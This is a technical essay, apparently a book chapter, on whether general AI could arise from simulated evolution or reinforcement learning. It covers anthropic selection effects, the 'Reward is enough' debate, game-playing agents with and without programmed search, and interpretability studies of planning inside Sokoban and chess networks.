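Humans may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and intelligence appears on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence appears on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it, which is an observation selection effect. A survey of lottery winners would be biased in the same way, because all of them would report having won, whatever the odds.

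How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten people or a thousand will exist, each alone in a room, and one of them wonders how many there are. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans. Everyone finds themselves in a room either way, so the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is also evidence that many observers exist, which makes a thousand people a hundred times as likely as ten.

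Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved favours neither easy nor hard evolution. Adding the self-indication assumption makes it favour easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would be that many times more planets with observers like us. Someone who accepts both assumptions should stay confident in easy evolution even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who gives some initial probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does.

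The selection effect weakens the claim that simulating evolution is computationally feasible much more than the claim that evolution can produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only about one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, evolution can still produce it, but an engineer would have to simulate far more planets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Crows, octopuses and hard steps

Some evidence is not subject to the selection effect. Humans were bound to find that their own ancestors had evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but not that other animals had evolved similar abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from the human one about 300 million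 years ago, evolved similar abilities. Without prior training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

This is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. If getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's took a very improbable accident, it is unlikely to have happened several times on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this stretch of evolution was probably not exceedingly hard, which removes some of the ways evolving human intelligence could have been hard.

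But luck could still have played a part earlier or later. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once on Earth. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made its brain unusually easy to extend. There is a precedent in eyes, which evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy but all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. No other species has independently reached the human level, which could mean that the last step is hard, or only that humans got there first, took over the niche and drove their closest competitors extinct. A crow's brain might also work by methods that don't scale up, much as a chess program can beat every human at chess and be useless for anything else.

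The timing of human evolution also suggests that it did not involve hundreds of "hard steps", which are steps that would usually take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in a row within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about four fifths of the way through. Of the planets that complete all n steps while habitable, about 0.8ⁿ would do so at least this early. That share is 80 percent for one hard step, 21 percent for seven, and about one in five billion for a hundred. Probably no more than one hard step came in the six million years since the ancestor humans share with chimpanzees.

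The calculation limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the timing. If that step was the origin of life, AI engineers can skip it, but if it was something subtle about neurons, they might be stuck on it without knowing. Shulman and Bostrom think that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it, which seems right for the argument from problem difficulty. The selection effect does not reduce the amount of computation artificial evolution would need.

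### "Reward is enough"

The best-known recent defence of the environment premise is a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh and two other DeepMind researchers. *Reward is enough* hypothesises that all the abilities people associate with intelligence can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. It also conjectures that powerful reinforcement learners, placed in complex environments, will in practice become generally intelligent. One can accept the hypothesis about what intelligence is for and still doubt the conjecture about how to build it.

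Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is less hunger. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Researchers usually give each of these abilities its own objective, and then have to work out how to combine them. The squirrel's abilities are already integrated because they all serve the same end. Silver and colleagues also think the choice of reward hardly matters if the world is rich enough. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, persuading people to help, and founding a company.

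"Reward is enough" distinguishes its hypothesis from the trivial claim that a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. A designer could reward an agent for grammatical sentences, but the paper argues that language should arise without such a reward, because an agent that can ask where the food is will eat more.

Their claim is wider than Christiano's in that it leaves the agent's design open. An agent may improve its policy directly or learn a model and plan with it, and designers may build in some knowledge from the start. Their main example of success is AlphaZero, which received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and learned to play openings, tactics and endgames well without a separate objective for any of them. This is good evidence for the environment premise, but AlphaZero relies on programmed tree search, so it can't show that a system could do without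 it. They also mention agents that learned Atari games by Q-learning, with no programmed search, but these had much narrower abilities.

### The critics

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat complains that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that it rests on repeated assertion. This is partly fair, because if a reinforcement learner fails to become intelligent, a defender can always reply that the environment was too simple or the learner too weak. Nobody can refute the hypothesis without an independent measure of how rich an environment is. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) traces the idea to behaviourism and to the economists' picture of a purely self-interested human. Doubtful origins don't make an idea false, and Silver and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent build up and use an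 internal state.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object specifically to a reward that is a single number. They accept that such a reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but not that it could produce the full range of human language and social intelligence, which involve balancing conflicting aims. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of aims. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises would not earn the highest reward under any weighting.

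For example, suppose a fast route through the maze scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a careful route scores 0 and 10, and a middle route scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the middle route always gets 4 and one of the other two gets at least 5. No weighted sum will therefore select the middle route, even though a user who cares most about whichever score is lower would want it. The builders could fix this by rewarding the robot with the lower of its two scores at the end of each run. That reward is still a single number, but it is not a weighted sum, and it gives the robot less guidance during the run.

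Vamplew and colleagues also mention priorities such as "safety first, with speed only to break ties", which no single number can represent in general. But if there are finitely many outcomes, a large enough weight on safety produces the same ranking. Their point about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that has learned about food and water separately can adjust at once when water becomes more important, whereas one that has learned only from their total has to learn again, unless its training already included such changes.

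Researchers also dispute whether a single number can express every goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet to be expressed this way. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the belief that every goal qualifies among the field's dogmas. The argument in "Reward is enough" can still hold if some goals don't qualify, because it needs only some that do, such as collecting pebbles. The exceptions would matter more to people who want the resulting AI to pursue human goals.

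### Possible or practical

The strongest evidence that Vamplew and colleagues offer comes from biology. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, company and sex. Pain demands an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the brain values food more highly when the animal is hungry. No single reward inside the animal seems to cover all this. Yet they acknowledge that evolution built these drives while optimising only for reproductive fitness, and that a learner with a single reward might likewise develop several internal ones. They argue that it would be more practical for people to design these rewards. They add that calling a squirrel a maximiser of "survival" doesn't tell anyone how to construct a reward that would produce a squirrel.

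Byrnes makes a similar objection in *Reward Is Not Enough*, where he imagines a deity designing the brain of a songbird that learns to sing by trial and error. The obvious rule is to give more reward for better singing. But the bird also decides how to divide its time between practising and looking for food. A bird that sings badly needs the most practice, but this rule would give it the least reward for practising, so it might give up. One solution is to send different rewards to different parts of the brain.

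One could instead reward the bird only for the number of chicks it raises. With enough lifetimes, it would learn both how to sing and how much to practise, but it has only one, and the reward would come far too late. Byrnes is writing about incentives that a single reward cannot feasibly produce, so he disputes the premise about feasibility. In the comments on *Reward is not enough*, he says he usually means a brain-like, model-based form of reinforcement learning rather than the model-free kind that Christiano named.

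Turing's worry about the poem is also a worry about how much experience a learner would need. Silver and colleagues answer that a learner receives much more than its rewards. It can learn which observations tend to come before a reward and treat these as signals, as the critic does when its forecast jumps after a left turn. It can also learn to predict its observations and plan with the predictions, and it can watch what other agents do. A model-free learner does without predictions of its observations. It can still watch others, but only its rewards will teach it to use what it sees. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they present efficient learning in complex environments as a challenge that researchers have yet to meet.

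## Game-playing agents with and without programmed search

Games are the easiest place to measure what programmed search adds to learning. Winning and losing give a clear score, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and researchers can often switch off a program's search and see how much worse its network plays alone. They usually measure strength with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 200 points above another should win about 75 percent of the games between them.

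### Agents that play without search

The first famous success was in backgammon. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a small neural network that estimated the chance of winning from any position. He trained it by temporal-difference learning and self-play, with the network choosing the moves for both sides. The earliest version received a plain description of the board, without any features from backgammon theory. After about 300,000 games, it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, including one he had trained on the choices of human experts.

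For each roll of the dice, this version played the legal move that led to the position with the highest estimate. It used the rules to look one move ahead but never considered the opponent's reply. The later versions, which came close to the best human players, also had hand-made features, and most searched through replies. TD-Gammon is therefore weaker evidence for learning alone than its reputation suggests. Backgammon is also unusually well suited to self-play, because the dice keep producing new positions even if the policy explores poorly.

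OpenAI Five was a much larger experiment. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base and can see only part of the map. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which each hero makes around 20,000 decisions. OpenAI trained a recurrent network with PPO and self-play for ten months, using about 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP) and the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in both games of a match. It then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

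The system had no programmed search and no model of the game, but its builders did simplify the task. They rewarded it for winning and also for intermediate results such as gold, kills and damaged buildings, wrote scripts that decided which items to buy, and limited the game to 17 of its more than 100 heroes. The network also received its observations as lists of numbers from the game's software, so it did not have to learn to interpret images.

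Game-playing agents may no longer need some of the help that earlier projects gave them. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy gradients and a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months. In another paper with the same title, Straka and Schmid explain that they dropped imitation of human games, shaped rewards and populations of training opponents, all of which earlier projects had relied on. Generals.io is simpler than Dota 2, and their simulator could run more than 40 million frames per second on one GPU, so their result doesn't prove that OpenAI could have left out its shaped rewards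 for Dota 2.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) played Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges forty pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. In such games, ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies. A policy may learn to bluff, then to call bluffs, then stop calling them once bluffing no longer works, which makes bluffing useful again. DeepNash's training method changed the learning process so that it settled near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The system was model-free and used no search or human games, but its network was designed for Stratego, with separate outputs for placing pieces, selecting one and moving it. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it reached third place on the Gravon games site. Training took about 5.5 billion games.

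AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, also played without programmed search, and reached a higher rank than 99.8 percent of ranked human players. But it started by imitating almost a million recorded human games, and only afterwards improved through model-free reinforcement learning against a league of other agents. Even then, training penalised it for departing too far from human play and rewarded it for following human players' opening strategies. Agents trained without the human data were far weaker. This is understandable, because an agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and random play will almost never build an army and use it well. AlphaStar therefore doesn't show that a network could learn to play StarCraft this well from a score alone.

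### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

No computer can examine every possible sequence of moves in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi.

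Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the AlphaGo Zero version of the method:

1. A network with random weights receives a board position. It produces a probability for each move and a value, which is its forecast of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a path through a growing tree of moves and replies. At each branch it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations found beyond that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
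3. When a simulation arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The search includes this value in the averages for all the moves on the path.
4. After the last simulation, the program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities and uses these to pick its move.
5. When the game ends, the program stores every position together with the search's probabilities and the winner. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities come closer to the search's and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
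6. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B only 10 percent. The search starts with A, but the positions beyond B turn out to be better, so B receives 1,200 of the 1,600 visits and its training target is 75 percent. In similar positions later, the network will give B a higher probability before any search, and the search can use more of its simulations to look further ahead.

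The search therefore gives much more detailed feedback than a reward does. REINFORCE would give every move in a winning game the same credit, whereas AlphaGo Zero gets a separate target for each position, based on how good the alternative moves looked after the search. But people have to supply the search procedure and the rules of the game.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, after three days and 4.9 million training games, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues call this proof that "a pure reinforcement learning approach is fully feasible". By "pure" they mean that it learned without human games, but AlphaGo Zero still used programmed search.

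AlphaZero's chess results also show how much learning can reduce the need for search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, almost 900 times as many. AlphaZero could manage with fewer because its network identified which moves were worth examining.

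### Strength with the search switched off

DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and tested it with and without search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 when the network alone chose its most probable move. By the standard Elo formula, this gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though no one can measure such a large gap directly.

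Still, the network alone had a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which ran a tree search on 176 GPUs. Later programs have shown much the same pattern. One is KataGo, an open-source Go program modeled on AlphaZero. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the network of one KataGo version played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman with more than 128 simulations per move. With 512 simulations, it was about 1,760 rating points stronger than without search. Each doubling of the number of simulations raised its rating by roughly the same amount.

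The networks behind these figures had learned to imitate the results of tree search in millions of positions, and they kept what they had learned when the search was switched off for a test. The figures therefore don't compare learning with search to learning without it. Finding out how well an agent can play Go without programmed search requires leaving search out of the training as well.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents QZero, a Go program that learns by a variant of Q-learning. Its network estimates the value of playing at each of the board's 361 points and of passing, and the program tends to choose moves with higher estimates. Q-learning has trouble getting started at Go because the estimates it learns from are random at first, so Liu and Wang began with an "ignition" stage that trained the estimates directly on the results of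 finished games. They also gave a small bonus for winning by a larger margin, so that the program would keep playing for points once the result was clear.

QZero trained for five months on seven GPUs, whereas AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate its games. Liu and Wang report that QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. That is impressive for so little hardware, but vague, because DeepMind's ratings for the different AlphaGo versions are up to 2,000 points apart. QZero shows that programmed search isn't necessary for playing Go well, but nobody has shown that an agent trained and playing without it can match AlphaGo Zero.

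### A search that learns the rules

AlphaZero's tree search needs an exact simulator, which the rules of the game provide. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learns a substitute. MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. Like AlphaZero's network, the third produces move probabilities and a value, but from a hidden state instead of a real board. The tree search runs entirely on hidden states.

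To train these parts, the system takes a stretch of a past game, feeds the real actions into the model one after another for five steps, and compares the predictions with what happened. It adjusts the weights to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real ones, the values closer to later results, and the probabilities closer to those of the search. Training does not require the hidden states to contain enough information to redraw the board. They can leave out the colour of the background in a video game, for example, if it doesn't affect the score.

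MuZero searches using a model it has learned. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. This weakens the argument that search only works where people can write down the rules. But it isn't evidence that learning alone is enough, because people wrote the search procedure.

### How much training can replace search

If a network can learn what a search finds, a builder can choose whether to use computing power for training or for search during play. Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and tested them with different amounts of search. Ten times as much training let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, down to a minimum of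 a single evaluation by the network.

At that rate, an agent that needs 150 evaluations per move could need only 10 if it were trained with ten times as much compute. Training happens once, while search runs at every move, so the extra training will save compute overall if the agent plays enough games. Jones used boards of at most nine by nine cells, and the rate may be different for larger games. All his agents also learned from tree search during training, even though they could do without much of it during play.

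Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind tried to separate the two uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021). They ran variants of MuZero on tasks that included simulated robots, video games, puzzles and a small version of Go, and turned planning on or off at different stages. Planning helped most during learning, when it produced better targets for the policy and more useful experience. Simple, shallow planning did as well as more complex methods except in the tasks that required the most reasoning. Planning alone was not enough to make agents do well in unfamiliar situations. These results are a difficulty for anyone who wants to build an AI from learning alone, because removing search from the finished agent would still leave it in training, where it helped most.

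In poker, however, search during play was very valuable. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It started with a strategy computed in advance, which treated many similar hands and bets as identical, and then calculated a more exact strategy for the situation at the table. Brown has since said in talks that letting a poker program search for about twenty seconds improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The comparison is rough, but the trade-off between search and training is very different from the one in Hex. One reason is that a poker strategy trained in advance has to cover an enormous number of situations, whereas a search only has to deal with the current one.

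### Stratego with search

The search methods that succeeded at poker don't work for Stratego, because the computation they need increases with the amount of hidden information. A Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego player's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. DeepNash's builders therefore didn't use search. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search method that needs less computation and uses it in a program called Ataraxos.

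Ataraxos first learns a policy by model-free self-play. A second network then learns from the recorded games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program uses this network to sample plausible arrangements of those pieces. It tries each candidate move with these arrangements, lets the policy play both sides for up to 40 further moves, and averages the values of the resulting positions. It then shifts its probabilities towards the moves that scored well.

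That last step is almost the same as a training update, except that it changes only the decision at hand and not the network's weights. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes a related method that uses policy gradients to improve its simulated games while choosing a move, without building a tree. The method was about 20 Elo points weaker than Monte Carlo tree search on average, and both were significantly stronger than the network alone. Search and learning can evidently use nearly the same mathematics, but Ataraxos still counts as a system with programmed search because people wrote the procedure.

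In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash, but DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The indirect evidence favours Ataraxos. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and its losses included games against Niemeijer and most of the other top players it faced. Its earlier ranking on Gravon is also less impressive than it sounds, because most players had left the site by then and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players.

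Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos needed about 160 million games, roughly a thirtieth of DeepNash's 5.5 billion.

It is tempting to credit search for this improvement, since search is the most visible difference between the two systems. But Sokota and colleagues also tested the same network with different amounts of search:

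| Ataraxos playing with | Seconds per move on one GPU | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 simulations, up to 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 simulations, up to 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| The same, without a penalty for departing from the network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The search Ataraxos used against Niemeijer added 123 Elo points and multiplied the computation per move by about 300. Ataraxos scored 85 percent against him, counting draws as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. Without search, the lead would have been nearer 180 points, and the network would still have been expected to score around 74 percent. This estimate is rough because Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo ratings are unreliable for Stratego, where good players have to randomise and differences in skill can look smaller than they are.

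Results from Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per player, provide more direct evidence. The network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws, and also beat two other world champions. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had had fifty games to study its style. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, the network alone played better than the previous best program, and search increased its lead. Most of the advance over DeepNash therefore seems to have come from better model-free training, with search adding a smaller but useful amount.

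The last row of the table shows that search can also make a program worse. Ataraxos's simulations assume that the opponent will play as its own network would. Unless the search is kept close to the network's policy, it finds moves that exploit the network's peculiarities and fail against anyone else. This is less of a problem in Go and chess because both players can see the whole board, and a move that works against the best reply also works against every other reply.

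### Chess without search

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind published *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Their transformer, with 270 million weights, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move and played the move with the highest estimate, without examining any replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. This seems like strong evidence for Christiano's route.

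Ruoss and colleagues trained the network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of chess moves. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in their positions, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced about 15 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. Stockfish evaluates moves by searching through huge numbers of continuations, so the result shows that a network can store much of what a search finds and apply it to new positions. It doesn't show that a network could have reached this level without a programmed search to learn from.

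The network's rating also depended on its opponents. Against other chess programs on Lichess it was only about 2,300, possibly because programs are better than people at punishing the occasional tactical mistake. The word "search" in the title means programmed search. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside another chess network, so a network may do some searching even if nobody programmed it to.

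### A fallback or a more general method

One commenter on an AI safety forum has described model-free learning as a fallback that is always available when people can't yet do anything smarter. The commenter considers it a useful first step but expects model-based methods to replace it, and thinks the computing power needed to reach AGI without them would be astronomical. On this view, a network like AlphaZero's is little more than a cache, which stores answers so that the search doesn't have to repeat work.

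The record in board games and poker supports much of this. Search made Go programs much stronger, and it improved Ataraxos even though its network was already excellent. A builder whose only aim is to win would use search whenever it was available. The description of the network as a cache fits Ruoss and colleagues' chess player well, but it fits DeepNash and OpenAI Five poorly because they never had a search whose answers they could store.

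The usual reply is that search needs a simulator, which Liu and Wang argue "greatly limits its generality". Even Sokota and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about search, recommend their method for problems where people can build a fast and accurate simulator. Dota 2 has an exact simulator, the game itself, but it would be far too slow for trying thousands of continuations before every decision. *MiniZero* (2023) mentions that researchers have also used AlphaZero's method outside games, to discover ways of multiplying matrices and to improve sorting algorithms. In both problems, a computer can work out the result of every step exactly.

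Search also needs a manageable number of actions. A program can list 250 possible moves per turn and use its network to pick out the promising ones, but it can't list the 10²⁶ actions possible at each step in StarCraft. Language presents a similar difficulty, which is one reason DeepSeek's researchers had little success with tree search on their reasoning model.

Both requirements can be relaxed. MuZero learns its simulator from experience, and later versions sample a few likely actions from the policy and search only among those. But a learned model's errors can grow with each simulated step, and the search will miss any good action that the policy never samples. Many of the tasks a complete AI would have to do, such as negotiating a contract or repairing a boiler, are more like StarCraft than Go in both respects. If learned models remain unreliable for such tasks, builders may have to use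 the fallback for a long time.

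## Planning found inside networks trained without a planner

Training might produce a search inside the network even where nobody can program one. If the walls of the maze move between runs and the robot still reaches the exit every time, the network may have learned to plan. Or it may have learned many rules of thumb, such as "prefer the wider corridor" and "don't turn back unless both sides are blocked". With enough rules, the robot could make the same moves as a planner in every maze anyone has tried. The difference is most likely to show in an unusual maze, where the rules may fail but a planner only needs to know how walls and corridors work.

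*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) counts a network as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The network doesn't need a separate model of its environment, so a model-free learner can qualify. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) sets a stricter standard for "search", requiring the network to generate several complete or partial plans, compare their predicted outcomes and select the best. A network that followed a single line of play a few moves ahead would have look-ahead but not search.

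Researchers can't tell what the network is doing just by watching the robot, so they examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. They often use a linear probe, a small formula trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the robot will later turn left at a certain junction. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations so that the probe predicts a right turn instead of a left, and see whether the robot then turns right.

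### Sokoban with time to think

Most of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled grid. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play Sokoban with an actor-critic method and no model of the game (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). Their most reliable design, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory is a grid laid out like the board, and the layer applies the same small calculation to every square and its neighbours.

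After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. Competing networks with planning built into their structure did worse. The best of these, which uses a learned model to simulate future moves, solved 84 percent in the same tests, although its inventors had reported 90 percent under somewhat different conditions. DRC(3,3) also worked on levels with seven boxes instead of four, losing only 3.5 percent of its performance.

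Guez and colleagues then made the trained network wait for up to ten steps before its first move. The network kept computing while the board stayed the same, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network without the grid did not improve. A network that only applied stored rules would have no obvious use for the extra time, though the added steps might also have helped just by letting information travel across the board. The team deliberately judged planning by behaviour, questioning whether a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. Their results therefore left open how the network solved the levels.

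Taufeeque and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights, and probes to predict which way a box would next move from each square. The probes identified at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Six steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, and the plan the probes found grew longer and more accurate during those steps. In levels that the network solved only with this extra time, its failed attempts without it involved pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the others.

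The agent sometimes gave itself time to think by walking in a circle before it touched a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and they improved by 0.96 points per step during the circle, compared with 0.60 at other times (on a scale where a perfect plan scores 100). When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and standing still replaced much of the circling. The network received no reward for thinking, but it received 10 points for finishing a level, and a hasty first push ruined enough levels to make a few extra steps worthwhile.

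Editing the activations for one square redirected a box in 49 percent of attempts. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided an obvious dead end, the figure rose to 82.5 percent. But they found no sign that the network held several plans at once or gave each plan a value, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

### Changing the plan to change the route

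Bush and colleagues studied the same question at the same time, using a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 250 million steps. Their probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a single square, and had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle themselves. Similar probes given the raw board instead did much worse.

The probes' outputs for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, many routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the activations first showed a direct route that wouldn't work, then changed to a longer, workable one.

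The most important test used two sets of 200 levels, each made up of 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. In the first set, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. In the second, it could push a box to its target by a short or a long path. The agent normally takes the short path. Bush and colleagues edited the activations so that they marked the squares on the short path as "never" and the start of the long path with the direction the agent or box would have to go. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent then solved 90 to 99 percent of the first set and 56 to 81 percent of the second by the long path. With edits of similar size based on untrained probes, it did so in 28 to 34 percent of the first set and 4 to 32 percent of the second.

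These plans became readable during training at about the same stage that the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. This is good evidence that it forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists of individual examples of the network replacing a bad route with a better one, and a network could correct a faulty route without comparing it with another.

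### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to particular weights. They call each of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. In 59 of these, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. A route that goes down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. The network builds such routes in roughly this way:

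1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate the first few squares of a route next to them.
2. In each round of calculation, other weights extend the routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a route straight ahead more readily than around a corner.
3. At an obstacle, the activation becomes negative. The extension weights pass the negative value back along the route, which erases the squares that led to the dead end.
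4. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 allowed the network, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. The team also found the main features in four other networks. However, 21 of the original network's 96 channels had no clear meaning.

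These findings partly answer the earlier doubt about search, because partial routes compete inside the network and it keeps one of them. The comparison is crude because the activations don't record how long a route is. A shorter route usually wins because it connects the box to the target first. The 2025 paper likens the activations to the action values in Q-learning and describes the network as an agent that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That description is reasonable if a race between routes counts as evaluating them. This race is much less like AlphaZero's tree search, which calculates an explicit value for each move it considers.

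### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban's rules are simple and local, but one chess move can affect the whole board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They examined its network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that passes each position through its 15 layers once. They selected about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate.

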